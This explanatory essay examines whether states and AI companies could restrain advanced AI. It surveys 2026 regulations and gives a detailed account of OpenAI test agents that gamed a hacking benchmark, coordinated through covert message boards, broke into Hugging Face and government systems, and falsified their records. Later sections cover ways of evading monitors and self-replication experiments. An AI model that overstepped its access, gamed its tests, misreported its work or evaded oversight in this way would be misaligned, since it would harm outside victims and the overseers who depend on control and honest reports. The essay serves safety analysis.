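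Cruz was negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would legally require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. It would reach the fourth level, prior approval, at least for models that officials choose to stop. But on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

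Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording after safety advocates criticised it.

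The two drafts differ most in who has to go to court. The Senate version lets officials stop a model first and leaves the company to persuade a judge that they were wrong, while Anthropic's version requires officials to persuade the judge before they can stop anything. This difference could matter a lot with a superintelligence, because the evidence might be a few odd test results that nobody fully understands. Officials who must prove an imminent catastrophe would probably lose, even if their worry was reasonable. But a company needs some protection from officials who block its model for political reasons, and an independent judge provides it.

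Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of these bills. Federal officials can therefore demand less from AI developers than they could in 2024, when the 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required reports on the largest training runs.

### The laws already in force

The European Union has the strongest law specifically about advanced AI models. Under its AI Act of 2024, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

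The Commission got the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and examine a model for itself, including through its source code. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines for developers that don't comply can reach 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers go beyond requiring disclosure, but a company still doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

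European officials could know about a dangerous training run before it finishes, but they have no express power to stop it. The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that. The European Commission could therefore have little authority over a company that kept its superintelligence for itself or avoided Europe.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

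Unusually, the California law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from such use. An official might therefore learn about a dangerous system long before its release, but would be relying on the company's own assessment and couldn't order the company to switch the system off. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic spends over $100 million a day on compute.

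New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will create an office to oversee large developers and give them 72 hours to report a safety incident. When the legislature passed it in 2025, the bill also prohibited the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later amended it to resemble California's law and dropped that prohibition, so the act will require developers to disclose information but will not let the state block a release.

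China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies that want to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Formally, companies file documents, but in practice regulators test the service and can keep it off the market. Regulators learn where the training data came from and how the model answers sets of test questions. Most of the review concerns illegal or politically unwelcome content, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in ways the review doesn't measure.

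The Chinese rules exempt research that doesn't serve the public in China, so they give officials no specific power over a training run. The government could presumably still stop a run, because it has plenty of informal influence over Chinese companies. The rules also focus on services, and it is less clear how far they apply to a company that only posts weights for others to download. ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* reports that China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Such standards could eventually cover training too.

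Britain has no comparable law for frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute tests many of the leading models, but by agreement with the companies. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international pledge called the "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office described in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Countries would commit to human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham plans to seek support for the compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He has indicated that a British AI bill should come later.

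| Measure | Level of oversight | Can officials stop a training run? | Can they stop a release? | What would they know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary pledge | No | No | Hacking ability of models that companies submit |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | No | No | Whatever companies choose to share |
| FTC inquiry | General law | No specific power | Possibly, after a legal case | Documents and testimony about past incidents |
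| EU AI Act | Disclosure, plus power to withdraw a model | No express power | Yes, in the EU | Large models, test results and serious incidents |
| California | Duty to disclose | No | No | Safety plans, incidents, risks from internal use |
| New York (from January 2027) | Duty to disclose | No | No | Safety plans and incidents |
| China | Prior approval of public services | No specific power | Yes, for public services | Data sources and answers to test questions |
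| Britain | Voluntary testing | No | No | Results for models that companies submit |

### A release may be too late

None of these measures gives an official clear legal power to halt a training run because the model might be dangerous. The strongest apply when a company offers the finished model to other people. Unlike most products, an AI can do harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI's model got into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July, so even a perfect inspection before release would have come too late to prevent it.

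A builder with a superintelligence might also have little reason to release it. The company could use the system to do research, trade shares or design better AI, and show outsiders only the results. A government that relied on release controls could oversee every product the company sold without inspecting its most powerful system. The best existing safeguard is California's requirement that companies report on internal use, though it depends on their honesty.

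The European and Californian laws also count training operations, which become a worse measure of danger as algorithms improve. The developer Magic matched a leading Chinese base model using roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, about a fiftieth of that model's compute. This was also a fiftieth of the European threshold and a five-hundredth of the Californian one. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 3 × 10²⁷ operations today will fall below California's threshold in about three years and Europe's in about five.

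The Commission can use other evidence to classify a smaller model as risky, but somebody has to notice the model first. Legislators could lower the thresholds every year, but would then also have to supervise a growing number of harmless projects. The thresholds make sense while the most dangerous models are also the most expensive. They would work badly against a cheap copy of an older dangerous model, or against a new method like the one Byrnes expects.

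In an emergency, a government might go beyond AI laws and cut off a data centre's electricity or send in the police. Most companies would probably obey a direct order from the president or prime minister. But American presidents face legal limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A company that believed its system was safe could fight an order in court, perhaps while the system kept running.

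### Whether the state should own the laboratory

State ownership would deal with several of these problems at once, since officials could stop a training run without waiting for a release. Aschenbrenner admits that governments are often incompetent and says he would almost never recommend this much intervention in an industry. He supports it here because he thinks private control would be worse. Rapid AI progress could require difficult decisions every week on unclear evidence, and he doubts that start-ups or ordinary regulators could handle them.

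The idea also appeals to people outside the national security world. Ackerman made a case for nationalisation in the news outlet Zeteo in October 2026. A publicly owned laboratory would at least avoid the conflict of interest that Senator Brian Schatz raised when he spoke in support of Warner's bill. He asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves instead of maximising their value.

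Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long opposed centralised control of AI. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, that many countries would ignore a ban or pause, and that attempts to reduce one existential risk can create others. The last point applies strongly to nationalisation, which would give the people who command the army control of the most powerful technology in the world.

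Nationalisation would also remove the useful separation between those who build an AI and those who inspect it. When an agency inspects a company's AI, the inspectors don't lose money or prestige by reporting a fault. If the government owns the laboratory, officials who find a serious problem have to tell their superiors that a national priority is failing. Secrecy would make this worse, because journalists, outside researchers and foreign governments would know much less about the system.

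A national project could make the race between builders safer or more dangerous. In one case of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging five moderately hostile teams into two cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to zero. But if the two teams are American and Chinese state projects, and each sees the other's victory as no better than a disaster, the chance is still 50%. A national project therefore needs reasonably good relations with its foreign rival to make the race much safer.

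The United States and China have taken a small step towards such relations. According to the Associated Press, they agreed in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump then played it down, saying that he hadn't wanted to do anything "because we're leading". A channel lets one government warn the other about an accident, but neither has promised to slow down or to let the other inspect its laboratories.

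A government could instead require permission for the largest training runs and keep inspectors in the laboratories, without changing who owns them. The builder and the inspector would stay separate, and officials could still stop a dangerous run. This arrangement would protect much less well against foreign spies than the guarded site Aschenbrenner describes, and officials would need enough expertise to know when to refuse permission.

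### If the state misuses it

A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still cause a catastrophe if the wrong person gave the orders. Aschenbrenner uses this to argue for state control. He thinks the head of a private laboratory could plausibly use a superintelligence to overthrow the US government, whereas courts, elections, laws and professional norms have kept the government's own power in check for centuries. He points out that the US military could already seize power, and that we don't deal with that danger by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

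But those checks depend heavily on people who can refuse. Aschenbrenner himself mentions generals who won't follow illegal orders. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers, police officers, civil servants and technicians, and any of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If AI systems did most of that work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a leader would need very few human helpers. The old institutions might then lose much of their power without any formal change.

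*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three forms of this danger. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems openly loyal to him. A small group could build secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI far better at strategy, persuasion and hacking than anything their opponents have. Heads of companies could do much of this as well as heads of state. A project that combined the government's weapons with a single laboratory's AI would make this even easier, because fewer people would have to cooperate.

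In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then moved to cut the company off from federal work. Anthropic could refuse only because the government didn't own it, though one can reasonably argue that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools.

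Both kinds of builder would be safer if no single person could give a superintelligence orders. Any dangerous use could require approval from several officials in different branches of government, and outside experts could check the system for hidden loyalties. Developers could also train it to refuse clearly illegal orders, even from the people in charge. This training makes restraint harder, because a system that can refuse to help with a coup can also wrongly refuse a legitimate order to shut down.

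Existing AI laws offer little protection against a government project. The European act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's rules cover services for the public, and California's cover private developers. If a state built a superintelligence in secret, oversight would be left to its own legislature, courts and security agencies, which would first have to find out that the project existed.

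## How well builders have restrained their own systems

Rich companies have already lost control of AI agents several times. The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI later published a 37-page account and outside researchers published a 91-page one. These accounts show much of what OpenAI knew at each stage and how it responded.

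### What OpenAI was testing

Before OpenAI releases its models, it tests how well they can hack so that it knows what safeguards they need. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because a model that refuses to try looks weaker than it is. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have had no internet connection. They could install software only through an internal server that kept copies of it.

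In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity specialist Joshua Saxe said that companies had run tests like this for years, but that the models' ability had changed.

OpenAI was testing two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers in a version with more safeguards. The other was a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be very persistent and to work well with other agents, and it drove most of the attack.

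OpenAI gave the agents 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible without cheating, and these agents rarely give up. The unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other while looking for ways to cheat.

### Four chances to stop

The trouble began on 8 May, during training, when an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get onto the internet through the software server, failed, and left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May other agents had found notes like this one and begun to write their own, and the server gradually became a message board.

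| Date | What the agents had done | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Swapped notes and reached the internet | A team saw both | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | Used the server to explore the internal network | An alarm led staff to ExploitGym and the message board | Decided that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Taken administrator control of the server and overloaded it | Staff found the takeover | Rebuilt the server and resumed tests on 7 July |
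| 19 July | Broken into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alarm | Stopped the test and began a full investigation |

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, points out that the team didn't tell senior managers about the message board when it saw it in May. Perhaps the board looked like a curiosity at the time. The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because by then the staff on call knew that agents were communicating without permission and using the server to get into other systems.

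On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' passwords, blocked the routes they had used, and told the server's developer about the flaw. But the managers in charge of incident response still didn't understand what the message board meant. They fixed the server but left the agents that had found the flaw with the same unsolvable tasks. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

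OpenAI's own training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a weakness in the setup, copied the original, and got full marks. Another agent had to change the time shown on a social media post. It found no button for this, so it gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Each success made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that this sort of probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. The company was relying on security barriers to contain a system that it had accidentally rewarded for getting around them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had.

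### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe how about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a message board that one of them had started on the evening of 8 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents went on to take part in the attack.

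Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting those flags. But they believed that the scoring program would read their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal.

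The agents got in using flaws in Hugging Face's systems and passwords that its users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access to groups of machines. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never took effect. Hugging Face said soon afterwards that the intruder had reached several passwords and a limited set of internal data, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with the public models.

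OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and only a few per cent of them joined the attack. But most of the others never found the message board, and more than half of the agents that did find it took part. The LessWrong copy of the investigation describes one agent that judged the others' activity to be malicious and refused to join.

Hugging Face noticed the intruder first and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. It learned that its own agents were responsible only because they also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model used keys left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access, while a separate group broke out of its sandbox by a different method. An alarm went off, and on 20 July investigators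 found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. The two companies compared their findings and realised that they were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI stopped the test that day, cut off most of the research systems' internet access, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every model in the family, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model. On 29 July it found one more version still running. OpenAI could clearly switch its system off once it knew it had to. But agents had been reaching the internet without permission for 12 days since the restart, and a victim raised the first public alarm.

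### Whether the agents went rogue

Many headlines said OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker. He thought the agent had simply cheated at its assignment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, even without a malicious goal. He added that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

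The later evidence gives both sides some support. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, so it is hard to say they were just following instructions. The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records investigators checked contained small falsifications. But OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to fool people as well as the scoring program. The agents wrote openly about their deceptions in their reasoning, where staff could have read them.

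Kaplan reassured readers in July, before most of this came out, that the model had finished its task and reported back. He may still be right that the agents had no ambitions beyond a good score, but like Omohundro's chess robot, they could cause trouble without any. Hobbhahn said of the builder's duty, "You have to be able to contain it." The agents were outside OpenAI's control, which is enough to make them rogue in the sense that matters for restraint.

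### What came out later

On 21 July, OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face attack, a day after it made the connection. It had already briefed the Trump administration, according to The Washington Post's *An OpenAI agent acted on its own to hack another tech firm*. It was much slower to disclose some other incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who revealed it |
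|---|---|---|---|
| Message board inside OpenAI | From May | August | OpenAI |
| Australian government portal | 18 June | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | September | Reuters, then OpenAI |

A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September that the agents' efforts to escape monitoring had been more extensive than the company had disclosed.

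The Australian incident is well established because both OpenAI and the Australian government confirm it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that an agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a data portal run by Services Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had reached both public and non-public data (The Information, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*). It did not open anyone's medical records. Australian officials heard about the breach almost three months after it happened. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have told them sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites*).

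*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang Liang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation, counts more than ten incidents in which OpenAI's systems misbehaved without being instructed to. Some agents tried to break into outside organisations, including the websites of US government agencies, though the summary doesn't establish that any agent got into the government sites. Others invented data or covered up their mistakes.

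Outsiders also had limited access to information about the July attack. OpenAI chose the questions and the dates, and could remove non-public information from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, and they praise the company for sharing more than a thousand complete records. They also admit that, while drafting, they were conscious of not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They looked at almost nothing from before 7 July, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. So there is good independent evidence of what the agents did, but the main account of what the staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI.

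According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later investigations to go further by trying to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take months.

### The people who objected

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story. The two employees said the company added no new security measures.

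This evidence is fairly strong because the reporters read the emails, and the complaint matches OpenAI's later admission that it had mainly monitored the models its programmers used and paid less attention to research systems. The case is also the clearest real example of the corner-cutting that the race models predict. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the company, called for new management in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

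OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and gives staff ways to raise concerns. According to Yang's summary, OpenAI had also slowed some of its AI development and was changing how it ran research and tests. However, independent security researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first dismissed their reports of flaws that exposed staff messages, source code and customers' chats.

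The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* says that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

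On 8 October, Bengio urged other safety-minded employees to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many of them did, the companies might find it harder to recruit, but they would also have fewer people like the two who sent the emails. Many worried employees have stayed. In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relayed an Axios report that researchers at both companies feared their newest internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely.

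### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has made changes to address the specific failures of May to July. Its riskiest tests can no longer reach the live internet, directly or indirectly, and each now runs behind two separate layers of network controls. The company is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in these defences. In training, it is adding penalties for unauthorised actions and setting limits at which staff would intervene.

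The biggest change is in monitoring. Software now checks the models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, and should alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI calls people at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff apparently needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

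That claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI designed the system after it knew what to look for, and the old alarms had also gone off, which wasn't enough. The company also found that the instructions and software it gives to ordinary users made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That helps customers, but it helps less in research, where companies deliberately remove safeguards to see what a model can do.

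Outside testers had already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and Redwood spend three weeks attacking the system it had in July. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the system, and that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring at all when the work began. OpenAI has made a real improvement since then. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same day as METR's report, it says that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

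The system also depends on models revealing what they are doing. Blumenthal's letter cited reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to audit than earlier models and more prone to deception. If a model wrote down less of its reasoning, software that reads it would catch less. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

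OpenAI has also withheld a model that it had planned to sell. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within its permitted scope and another of whether it reported its actions accurately. Customers had expected the model in October (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

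OpenAI's decision is a good example of restraint. The company measured a problem and gave up a launch because of it in the middle of a close race. The decision came amid intense public criticism, one day before the White House accord, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have made it in a quieter month. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, since it released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Giving up a superintelligence for years while rivals carried on would be a much harder test.

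### Other companies and other testers

Other builders share OpenAI's problem. According to Yang's summary, Google, Meta and Anthropic have each disclosed cases in which their strongest systems left a test environment and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos and two by GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, 2026, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). The agents created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to real people. After somebody questioned its actions, one agent reportedly altered earlier records and considered continuing under another name. The institute stopped the incident within about an hour and knew of no harm, according to eSecurity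 Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

Sometimes builders fail to restrain a model because of a simple setup error. The security company Irregular was running tests for OpenAI and connected one to the internet by mistake. The model then broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional company it was supposed to attack. OpenAI says the model didn't need a sophisticated escape to do this. AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* notes that Anthropic had disclosed a similar error a week earlier. A model can't be blamed much for attacking a target that looks like its assignment, but the builder has still failed to restrain it if it can't keep the test offline.

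We shouldn't use these counts to rank the companies. OpenAI has the most known incidents, but it may run more risky tests, or have searched its records more thoroughly after July. The 17 actions by Mythos came from a few connected patterns of behaviour, so they aren't 17 independent failures. The counts would also miss any agent that hid its tracks well, and they leave out the thousands of tests in which agents stayed where they belonged. The incidents show that money and expertise don't guarantee control, but we can't use them to estimate how often control fails.

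### Anthropic's low-risk claim

A better measure would be how often different models overstep in the same situations. Anthropic tested this in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often each model used passwords or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside the sandbox |
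|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 therefore overstepped about 13 times less often than Mythos 5, even though it is better at finding software flaws. Builders can evidently make a model more capable and better behaved at the same time, which is one of the most encouraging results for the restraint claim. But small rates matter when a company runs many agents. At 3.1%, a group of 20,000 would include about 620 that overstepped, and at Hugging Face the agents shared whatever any one of them discovered. (Anthropic designed its sandbox to be easy to leave, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.)

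Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute reports that an early version considered this possibility in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work, and Anthropic accepts that this makes real behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement from 39% to 3.1% could come from models getting better at recognising tests, but nobody seems to know how much.

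Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. METR examined an earlier version of this claim, covering the company's models as of July 2026, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this judgment mostly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the same methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

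Anthropic let METR see this material and publish an unflattering verdict, which counts in its favour. But the main reason not to worry about a catastrophe in July was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and by definition that wouldn't be true of a superintelligence. Its builders would have to rely on safeguards and training, in which METR had the least confidence.

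## Whether states and companies could stop a rogue system

If a builder loses control of its system, other companies and governments might still be able to stop it. President Trump sounds confident that they could. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that we "always have something to stop them". Whether he is right depends mostly on how capable the system is and on how many copies are running by the time anyone notices.

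### What a rogue system needs

An AI that has escaped its builder still needs a computer to run on. According to METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), to keep going and spread by itself, an AI has to make money, use it to get more computing power, and install copies of itself on new machines. METR didn't require the AI to steal its own weights, because a person might already have leaked them.

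Each of these needs gives defenders a chance to notice the system.

| What it needs | How it might get it | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Rent them or break into them | Unexpected bills and busy chips |
| Money | Freelance work or fraud | Identity checks and complaints from victims |
| Access | Steal passwords or open new accounts | Logins that no employee can explain |
| Copies | Send its weights to other machines | Very large file transfers |

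According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security team caught the misbehaving agents in its own hacking tests on 28 July by noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems. But companies that work with AI move huge files every day, so the same transfers might go unnoticed there.

A rogue system that had to pay for its hardware would start out small. An A100, an older data-centre chip, costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so an income of $1 million a year would keep about 57 to 114 of them running. The largest known data centre has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s, which are faster chips. But in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AIs spreading on a large scale. They estimated that taking 5% of the money criminals make from email fraud against businesses would bring in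 hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $100 million would rent at least 5,700 A100s for a year, which is a lot for a criminal operation but tiny compared with what the big AI companies own.

### Tests of self-copying

AISI measures the necessary skills separately, with a set of tests called RepliBench. Some require a model to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

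The models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to those machines. Success at separate steps can make the whole job look easier than it is. If a model has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps, it completes all four only 13% of the time. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen any model try to copy itself without instructions.

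Later tests combined the steps. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) required a model to transfer all its weights to another machine and run there. One open-weight model managed this in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the second machine.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required models to break into a server before copying a model onto it. Each agent got one prompt and the address of a server with a single known type of flaw. It had to find the flaw, get control of the server, copy a model and its supporting software across, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded only if the copy answered questions. The Claude and GPT models copied Alibaba's open-weight Qwen because they had no access to their own weights.

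| Model that did the work | What it copied | Successful attempts, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | Itself | 33% |

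Claude's score rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Opus 4.6 is now several releases old, so the best current models would probably do better. The smaller Qwen model, running on a single A100, also completed a chain. It started on a machine in Canada, broke into one in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy then took over a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

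The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. They had no firewalls or intrusion alarms, and they stored passwords where an intruder could find them. The researchers also chose machines with suitable chips, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with enough hardware is probably the main obstacle to self-copying in the real world.

The speed is more worrying, because one copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with a 2024 estimate that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before defenders remove it. In the simple calculation below, every copy attacks one new machine an hour.

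| Chance that an attack succeeds | New copies if defenders take 2 hours | If they take 1 day | If they take 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.7 | 8 | 80 |
| 6% | 0.12 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.24 |

Defenders who take ten days would need to hold the success rate below about 0.4%, while those who take two hours could tolerate 33%. So they need to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to catch every copy at once. The calculation leaves out the shortage of suitable machines, which would slow any real outbreak, and assumes the copies don't learn from their failures.

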